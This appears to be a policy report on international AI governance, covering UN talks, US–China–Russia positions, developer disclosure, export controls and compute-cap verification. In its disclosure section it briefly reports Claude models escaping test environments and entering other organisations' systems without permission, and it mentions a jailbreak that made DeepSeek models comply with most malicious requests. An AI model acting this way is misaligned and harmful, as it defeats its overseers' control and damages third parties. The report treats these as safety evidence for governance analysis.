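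The UN talks on AI killer robots ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia had weakened the text, which left open whether future measures would be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could focus on its shortcomings.

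Campaigners mostly blamed Russia, but the United States, Britain, France and Germany also resisted binding rules, according to BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a short summary of a *Guardian* report. When one state is sure to object, others can keep quiet and let it take the blame, so a consensus forum tends to hide how many governments oppose a text.

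The conference closed the day after Bessent announced the Trump–Xi understanding on military AI. Under the loosest wording Bessent used, a president could keep to that understanding and still refuse a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate it in a forum that does not require consensus. In the 1990s, governments tired of slow progress in Geneva negotiated a ban on anti-personnel mines outside the talks there, and in 2008 others did the same for cluster bombs. The United States, China and Russia have joined neither treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons reached this way might be strict, but it probably wouldn't bind these three states, whose weapons matter most.

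### Russia's call for rules that include everyone

Russia opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons but calls for common rules on AI in general. On 1 October 2026, at the annual meeting of the Valdai Discussion Club, Vladimir Putin said the world needed to work out, in good time, rules for using AI, RIA Novosti reported. Its bulletin gave no details of the rules.

His foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had said more about how to make such rules. In a speech to the General Assembly on 26 September, Lavrov argued that the UN, rather than closed mechanisms, should have the central role in international information security. He added that states could draw up generally accepted rules for AI only on an equal footing and with all countries taking part, according to Life.ru's *Правила для ИИ и безопасность в сети* (2026). He spoke the day after Xi ended a visit to Washington during which the United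 States and China agreed on a dialogue without Russia. Lavrov didn't mention that agreement in the remarks Life.ru quotes, but it is the kind of arrangement he was objecting to.

Deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov had made the same case in July, at the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He said only the UN could guarantee equality between states and non-interference in their internal affairs, according to Sputnik's *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026).

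Such rules would suit Russia. It could not be left out if every country must take part, and it could block anything it disliked if every country must agree. Non-interference would also make inspections hard to justify, because inspecting a Russian data centre is interference almost by definition. Russia could therefore sincerely support this kind of rule-making without ever facing a rule that restricted it.

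Lavrov's complaint has some merit, though, because an agreement between only Washington and Beijing would not cover Russia's nuclear command or its use of Chinese open-weight models.

### The Russian resolution of November 2026

Russia set out its ideas in a draft resolution that the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved in late November. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). China was not among them, although the draft repeats much of what China says about AI and poorer countries.

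The draft has 13 points and does not cover military uses of AI. It supports the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. One clause requires respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The draft also affirms the UN's central coordinating role and stresses technology transfer, digital sovereignty and cultural and linguistic diversity, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). Digital sovereignty generally means a state's control over the technology and data inside its borders.

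The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, so about 41% of the UN's 193 members voted for it. The Russian accounts give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47. The same article gives 47 abstentions for a trade resolution, so its figure for the AI draft may be a mistake. The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 were adopted without a vote.

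The two sides explained the opposition differently. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported that Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said Western states were using pretexts to delay important decisions, most clearly on technology sharing and development aid. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) also reported that Western countries particularly disliked the principles on the open exchange of technology.

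The opponents gave other reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. On behalf of the European Union, Ireland objected that the text did not keep to an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before proper discussion had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Britain pointed out that the text had no consensus.

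The American reason partly confirms the Russian account. Chumakov acknowledged that some states had said the draft paid too much attention to open-source technology, which is probably the same objection as the American complaint that it favoured particular technologies. Russia says it removed the most contentious passages during the negotiations, but it kept the passage on technology transfer.

The UN General Assembly had already agreed to discuss open models when it set up the Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) lists the development of open-source software, open data and open AI models among the topics. Governments that accepted that list were not against discussing openness, but they may have objected to Russia's emphasis on it, or to Russia's sponsorship during its war in Ukraine. Not all developing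 countries followed Russia either. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poor countries had no secured funding to participate properly in the next Dialogue.

Russia's critics also accused it of starting a parallel negotiation, which Russia denied. Russia has long made the same complaint about others in the talks on autonomous weapons, which it insists should stay in Geneva. It can block any text there by itself, whereas in the General Assembly it can win with a majority of those voting. The United States also chooses forums that favor it, and prefers to deal with China one to one because it has more influence that way.

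### Does the state that is behind gain most from sharing?

Suppose American methods produce a model that scores 100 on some test, Chinese methods produce one that scores 90 and Russian methods one that scores 75 (these numbers are invented). If all three states share everything and each can then reach 100, Russia gains 25 points, China gains 10, and the United States gains nothing and loses its lead. On these assumptions, the state furthest behind should argue hardest for sharing and the leader should resist it.

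Russia's conduct fits this pattern. It calls for technology transfer in civilian AI, where its own developers say they are behind. It left military AI out of its draft and resists rules on autonomous weapons. It is using these weapons in a large war and has experience with them that others would like to have. If Russia believed in openness as a principle, it could have offered to share that experience too.

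Being behind in AI doesn't fully explain the states' positions, however. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when it led one resolution and backed the Chinese one, and its position changed because its government changed. China trails the United States in compute, yet its companies give away the weights of leading models, which a state interested only in receiving information would not allow.

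The invented example also covers only capability information. But incident warnings could help the leader as much as anyone, because a country with weaker models can have accidents that the leader has not yet seen. If Russia wanted to propose something Washington had a reason to accept, a duty to report serious AI accidents would have been a better choice than technology transfer.

Russia also offered nothing in return, unlike the laggard in Stafford and Trager's model. In its draft, Russia asks for the transfer without any restraint on the receiver, so even a leader that wanted to slow the race would have no reason to agree.

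### China's proposed organisation

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and said China would share its experience and products, especially with the global South. China published a plan for global AI governance at the same time. Xi promoted the organisation again at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November.

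Li's proposal is mainly about spreading AI. Members would get help with training engineers, building data centres and using open models, and would work towards common standards. It didn't include inspections, a ceiling on training compute or any duty to disclose what a country's laboratories are building. The proposed body would match only the half of the International Atomic Energy Agency's work that promotes nuclear technology, although its name may suggest a closer resemblance.

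China has good reasons to want such a body. It is behind the United States in AI but far ahead of nearly everyone else, so it can ask the United States to share and offer help to other countries. Countries that learn on Chinese models are likely to buy Chinese cloud services and, if Huawei can make enough of them, Chinese chips. China's existing AI partnerships are mostly with countries in the global South, which would also make up most of the organisation's members.

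Chinese officials say the UN should remain at the centre of AI governance, and in 2024 Fu called it "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". A body based in Shanghai could complement the UN, or China could turn to it whenever the UN moved too slowly. It would affect relations between rivals only if the United States joined, and the US government is unlikely to accept AI rules made in Shanghai because it already refuses to have them made at the UN.

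### American objections to UN governance

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the 40 experts the secretary-general had chosen for the scientific panel. Its representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

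This exaggerates the panel's role. Its members write a yearly report on existing research and can't regulate anybody. In February, only Paraguay voted with the United States, which had let the resolution creating the panel pass six months earlier.

The objection makes more sense as a worry about where the process could lead. Most UN members build no frontier models, so a majority could vote for technology transfer without giving anything up, and 79 of them did so in November. The United States may reasonably doubt that such a majority would write rules it could accept. That is a reason not to let the Assembly decide on binding rules, but it doesn't explain why the United States should oppose a shared summary of the science. Such a summary could give American and Chinese negotiators a set of facts that neither side had written.

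Ukraine abstained in the February vote for a narrower reason. It had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, who it said helps run a large state-owned bank. The experts serve in a personal capacity, but an employee of a state bank in Moscow can hardly contradict the Kremlin in public, and many Chinese scientists can hardly contradict their own government either.

### How much a vote costs

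The Biden administration voted for UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but it opposed a binding treaty in the Geneva talks, where a text could have become law. It preferred voluntary standards. It could take both positions because the Assembly votes created no obligation.

A vote in favour is therefore weak evidence that a government would comply with a rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all governments would comply with a limit. Those governments vote for a resolution supporting it 95% of the time, and those that would cheat do so 80% of the time, because they lose nothing by it. A yes vote then raises the chance that a government would comply from 50% to only 54%, while a no vote lowers it to 20%. By this reasoning, Russia's repeated votes against the resolutions on autonomous weapons are stronger evidence about compliance than the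 votes of the 150 or so states that supported them.

The Trump administration often seems to vote based on the forum, whereas the calculation assumes that governments vote on the content of a text. The administration rejected UN talks on AI in February 2026 and agreed to talks with China in September, so its record in New York is a poor guide to what it would accept in a bilateral deal. Russia's record is a little more informative, because it took the same position on autonomous weapons in both New York and Geneva. Even so, Russia suspended New START but said it would stay within the treaty's limits, so refusing one kind of obligation does not rule out every kind of restraint.

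China's position is the hardest to judge. As long as the United States and Russia are sure to block a binding treaty, China can support a ban in speeches, or abstain, without risk of having to comply with one. Its real preference would become clear only if the other two stopped objecting. The Geneva mandate runs until 2028, before the next American president takes office in January 2029.

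## What governments and companies disclose and withhold now

A government's current disclosure practices are better evidence of what it might share with a rival than its votes at the United Nations, because it can lose a secret or a lead by disclosing information but not by voting. For now, developers mostly either report confidentially to their own government or publish publicly.

| Kind of information | Leading American developers | Leading Chinese developers |
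|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Confidential reports to California, some accidents made public | Reports to Chinese regulators, little made public |
| Testing methods | Public in outline | Public for banned content, patchy for catastrophic risks |
| Measured capabilities | Scores at release, private tests before it | Scores at release, and anyone can test the weights |
| Compute | Rarely public | Sometimes public |
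| Training methods | Mostly secret | Often described in papers |
| Weights | Secret for the best models | Public for many of the best models |

### What American developers must report

California has the main American disclosure law, in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

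California gives AI companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. Theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a company need not report that a foreign spy copied its best model if nobody is hurt. California keeps the reports out of its public records, but the office will publish a yearly anonymised summary from 2027. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report.

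The federal government has no comparable public law. In 2023, Joe Biden ordered developers to report large training runs and safety test results, but Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Bessent says that federal reviews of new models are voluntary but that the administration may intervene if a company goes ahead despite safety concerns (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

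In practice the reviews seem stricter than that. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares them to a secret regulatory regime. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of VandeHei's report, states that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The US government therefore has test results for unreleased models that it could trade with China, but Chinese negotiators can't know how many results it has.

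The administration had not published its framework for these reviews by mid-October. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that this left it unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing those models with other governments. Under a strict reading, even Britain might lose access, although its AI Security Institute has tested American models before release.

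On 29 September, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee all three, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The auditors report to the company's board, so a foreign government would see their findings only if the company published them.

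Companies publish reports of some accidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed test incidents. Anyone in Beijing or Moscow can read these accounts, so some incident information already reaches rivals without a dedicated channel for sharing it. But each company decides when to publish, which may be weeks too late for anyone whose computers an AI agent has reached.

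American companies also report to one foreign authority. The EU's AI Act requires developers who sell in the EU to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, report serious incidents and provide technical documents on request. The Commission keeps the sensitive parts confidential. Chinese companies that offer such models in Europe have the same duties. Companies accept these rules because they want European customers. The United States and China cannot easily offer each other's developers the same incentive while each tries to keep the other's AI out of sensitive parts of its economy.

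### Chinese filings and Russian gaps

China requires more paperwork before release than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The government's technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. In a sample of at least 1,000 answers, 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

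Most of the 31 risks concern what a model might tell its users, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination or stolen trade secrets. A model that is very good at hacking could still pass. The rules also don't cover models that are never offered to the Chinese public, so a company could run a powerful model internally without filing it. The regulator publishes the names of approved services and their owners, but foreigners see little else.

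China's standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. This non-binding guidance covers severe dangers, including loss of control and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025 by publishing tests of leading models, including American ones, for hacking, help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. Those methods are available to Americans, so testing methods are the kind of safety information that China has shared most clearly.

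Chinese network operators must report major cybersecurity failures within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. These deadlines are much shorter than California's 15 days. But the rules cover cybersecurity in general, and an AI agent that misbehaved without breaking into anything might fall outside them. The reports go to Chinese authorities, who decide whether to share them with anyone else.

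Russia places few requirements specifically on AI developers. Its main commitments on AI ethics are voluntary, and its binding rules mostly cover personal data, banned content and special zones where companies may test new technology. Vladimir Putin said in November 2026 that Russia should set its own requirements for the safety and behaviour of its models, but it had mostly not yet done so. Russian companies nevertheless publish some model weights. Sberbank released a GigaChat model with about 700 billion weights in November 2025. The Kremlin would have few domestic safety reports to share, and foreigners know least about Russia's military systems, which are the most important.

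### Did companies keep their safety promises?

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish policies on which risks they would not accept and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. Twenty companies eventually signed. By the end of 2025, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, had counted twelve such policies. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published one, but none of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had. Three of the six signatories from other countries had also done so. Three Chinese companies are a small sample, and the commitment did not cover DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which never signed.

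In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on whether they had kept their promises to the Biden administration, using only what each company had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. An outsider can't tell whether a zero reflects poor security or good security that the company refuses to describe. The same ambiguity would weaken any international agreement that relied on companies' published reports.

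Unlike that audit, two indexes published in December 2025 included Chinese companies. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded companies on how they assess and manage risks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford and other universities, scored developers on how many of 100 facts they had disclosed about a model, such as its training data and compute.

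| Company | Safety grade | Transparency score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 35 |
| Google | C | 41 |
| Meta | D | 31 |
| xAI | D | 14 |
| DeepSeek | D | 32 |
| Alibaba | D− | 26 |

The three leading American companies did clearly better on safety, but Meta and xAI were about level with the Chinese companies. On transparency, the five American companies averaged 33 and the two Chinese companies 29, a difference that adding one more company could erase. Nationality is therefore a rather poor predictor of disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's opposition to superintelligence may make its panel grade harshly, but that should affect all the companies equally.

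### Why Chinese companies give away their weights

Weights are the most sensitive thing a state could share, according to the ranking at the start of the report. Yet Chinese companies release theirs to everyone, including the Pentagon, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret. The companies do this for business reasons, and neither government's diplomats arranged it.

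A company with the best model can charge a high price for access and would lose those sales by releasing the weights. A Chinese company with a slightly weaker model and few chips would lose fewer sales, because it can't serve many customers anyway. It also gains more from a release, because customers can run the model on their own chips and developers around the world build tools for it. Those customers include foreign companies that would never send their data to a Chinese server. If the Chinese company took the lead and had plenty of chips, it would probably become less interested in openness.

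China's openness did not fit the previous section's hypothetical example of sharing, but it gives the United States, the current leader, little that it needs. The United States learns some design ideas from Chinese models but already has better models, while Russia and many other countries gain a lot.

Chinese developers often publish more than their models' weights. DeepSeek reported training its December 2024 model, V3, on 14.8 trillion fragments of text, with 37 billion weights active for each fragment, in about 2.8 million chip-hours. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active weight per fragment, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by the chip-hours gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip, a believable rate for the Nvidia H800 chips DeepSeek reported using, so the figures are consistent with one another. They don't show what DeepSeek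 spent on failed experiments or what else it was training.

Open weights also let CAISI test Chinese models without Beijing's help. In 2025 it downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own computers. When testers used a common trick for getting around safety training, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models used for comparison complied with 8%. China can't do this to the best American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there. A Chinese tester would need an account through another country and would see only answers that passed through the company's filters.

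This kind of checking would end if Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, which they could do next month.

### Does Beijing now worry about open models?

Bessent told Axios in October 2026 that China "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", Brown reports. He said an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic had made the Chinese see how powerful the technology was. Bessent was describing talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng that covered uncontrolled agents and criminals or terrorists using AI for cyber or biological attacks.

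The Kimi incident doesn't fit Brown's point well. A leak of Chinese data to an American company is a reason to control what an AI agent can send abroad, and keeping the model's weights secret wouldn't necessarily have prevented the leak. Brown also mentions that China's spy chief warned in September about AI in "cognitive" warfare against the government. That warning is about control of information, and an American chatbot might worry the spy chief more than a Chinese one.

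China's 2025 safety framework is better evidence. It warned that flaws in an open model can spread to everything built on it and that criminals can adapt such models, so Chinese officials had recognised the danger a year before Bessent said they were discovering it. They have done little about it in public. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro after Bessent's interview, and such a prominent company is unlikely to have done so against the government's wishes.

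Bessent also has reasons to describe Beijing this way. In July he threatened Chinese model makers with sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026), and China would be easier to press into restricting open releases if it regretted them. But in September he told Congress that the United States needed more open models of its own to compete, according to Revell's *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026). If both countries followed his advice, American companies would release more and Chinese companies less. However, RIA Novosti reported on the day of the interview that he had ruled out giving China access to American AI technology.

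### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research there. Few outsiders have had so much access to a frontier developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the METR staff's work amounted to about two and a half full-time jobs, and they held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use.

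METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but called this judgement very uncertain. When it included models from all developers, the rate was only 1.4 times the earlier one.

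The public received these estimates without the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Their agreement still let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

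Anthropic's August risk report shows the effect of such editing. The public version said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader in Beijing with only the public report would have got a slightly too reassuring picture, even if every sentence in it was true.

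METR had much less trouble studying whether AI agents inside companies might escape control, which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it do for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apart from the redactions the report notes, the companies removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Evidence of how an agent misbehaves is safety information, and company lawyers seem to approve its release more readily than evidence of how the company works so fast. The comparison is rough because METR had deeper access in the later study.

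METR's role at Anthropic resembles that of the neutral inspectorate that Coe and Vaynman consider, which would report its conclusion and keep the evidence secret. But such a conclusion would persuade only governments that trust the evaluator, and China's government has no more reason to trust an American nonprofit than the US government has to trust a Chinese one. METR has shown some independence by judging in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion about risk (METR 2026). Even reports from a trusted evaluator could do harm, since Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that learning how fast a rival is progressing may make others hurry.

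### The weaknesses in cryptography

The second refusal concerned a danger to everyone who uses the internet. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies announced this in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They had promptly told the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates they found the weaknesses.

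Constantin reports that private talks with the NSA and CAISI had begun in the summer, and that Google also took part to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. American intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results and use them.

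Britain is the only other government known to have been told privately. Its National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The companies named only the American government in their statement. The NSA may have told other close allies, but by 6 December there was no public sign that anyone had given China or Russia more information than newspapers had published.

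The American agencies did warn everyone. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, they announced on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and the NSA urged the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Post-quantum encryption rests on different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect the American standards for it. Those standards are public, so a bank in Shanghai can adopt them without knowing what is wrong with its old system.

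In this case, safety information is unusually easy to separate from capability information. A warning to stop using a vulnerable system protects people, while instructions for breaking it mainly help attackers. Sharing the methods with Beijing would add little to China's defence and a lot to its ability to read other people's messages. The warning also helps attackers somewhat, because a Chinese laboratory now knows that searching for such weaknesses is worth the compute. But the companies point out that the same laboratory might have found them anyway.

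Anthropic did publish a different discovery that week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, and that independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Because Anthropic published this harmless result but withheld the dangerous one, scientists in rival countries could expect a biased sample of what American models can do.

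American intelligence agencies may have had mixed feelings about the warning, because an agency that reads foreign messages benefits when other countries are slow to change their encryption. China's standard for digital signatures uses elliptic curves, one of the older kinds of mathematics used in cryptography. The companies haven't named the affected algorithms, so outsiders don't know whether that standard is among them. The NSA still warned the world, probably because American banks and the military had more to lose.

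Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their software products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and has barred anyone from passing an unpublished flaw to a foreigner other than the product's maker. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a tool used by a great many websites, and told the American foundation that maintains it, as most security researchers would consider right. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it. A Chinese developer whose AI model found a similar flaw today would have good reason to tell the Chinese government first and delay telling anyone abroad.

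### Rules that stop the flow

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Under its rules, a chip's score is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Since January 2026, exporters have been able to apply for licences, which are decided case by case, for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, far above the 21,000 limit.

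These hardware controls also discourage disclosure. If China declared its compute honestly, it would have to include smuggled chips, and American investigators could use the declaration to find the smugglers. China would probably want an amnesty before it declared anything.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing any. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. Washington should learn more from licence applications about who rents which chips. But if Chinese developers move their training to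 Huawei chips in China, Washington will see less of it than when they rented from companies that buy American hardware.

American companies also try to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each reply were 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, the total would be about 16 billion tokens, or about a thousandth of the text in DeepSeek V3's initial training. But good examples of difficult tasks are far more useful for training than ordinary text, so a small amount can help a lot.

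Developers defend themselves by closing accounts and by hiding the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder to copy, but also makes it harder for outside safety researchers to check whether a model is planning to deceive its user. It therefore protects information about capabilities but also withholds some safety information from the public, including Americans.

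China also restricts the AI technology and expertise that leave the country. Its list of controlled technologies has included some AI methods since 2020, and in January 2026 its commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, complied with its export rules. In early 2025, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, Chinese authorities advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports and could not travel abroad freely.

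China's government has good reason to fear that an engineer will be hired, questioned or arrested abroad. But Ding's account of the nuclear locks suggests that complicated safety methods pass between rivals only through specialists who have known each other for years. People in the United States can download a Chinese model's weights within hours, but the engineer who knows how the model failed its safety tests may have to stay in China.

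## Whether compliance with an AI limit could be checked

Governments now know only what developers choose to tell them about most unreleased models. To enforce a limit, they would need evidence they could trust even if a company and its government were working together to hide something. To verify a treaty that banned using more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, for example, inspectors would have to register the world's AI chips, find the buildings that house them, confirm what the chips computed, and look for undeclared sites.

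*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early plan for this. At random moments, software built into each chip would save a hash of the model weights in the chip's memory. A hash is a short code computed from data that changes completely if the data change at all. The developer would keep a full record of the training run, including its data, its settings and copies of the weights along the way. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the saved hashes and ask the developer for a training record that produces them. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

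Inspectors could keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of chips. If 29,000 of a country's million registered chips had been used in a forbidden run, a sample of about 80 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch any run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within a month of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors at the time. The estimate assumed ten million chips worldwide, all with the logging software. There are now about twice as many chips, and hardly any have the software.

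Later researchers added methods that don't depend on the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 experts and describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. It concludes that states could eventually be confident about each other's compliance. Until engineers have done much more work, however, a determined cheat could probably get around the first three.

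### How visible a breach would be

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP lasting 100 days takes about 29,000 H100 chips, at the working speed assumed earlier of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. Each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so together they draw about 40 megawatts (MW), as much as some 33,000 American homes.

Most published proposals set the cap somewhere else. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, according to its *Summary* (2026). MIRI's draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². The coalition would also ban using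 more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, and require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to register it. DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2024, more than three times the proposed limit for a training run.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with seven other proposals, only three of which name a cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets it at 10²⁵. Andrea Miotti and colleagues set it at 10²⁷, as does the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The table shows what a run would need to reach each cap.

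| Cap in FLOP | Proposed by | H100s needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ | The example used here | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 290,000 | 400 MW |

A hundred H100s with their cooling fit in a 12-metre shipping container, so three containers could hold enough chips to break the MIRI limit. Breaking the loosest limit would take one of the largest data centres in the world. A strict limit leaves a wider margin of safety, but outsiders would be unlikely to see a breach, so they would have to rely almost entirely on knowing where the chips are.

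### Registering the chips

New chips would be the easiest part to check because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes nearly all the processors, only three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors in a few factories could record the serial number of nearly every chip as it left. Chinese factories would need inspectors too, since TSMC doesn't make Huawei's chips.

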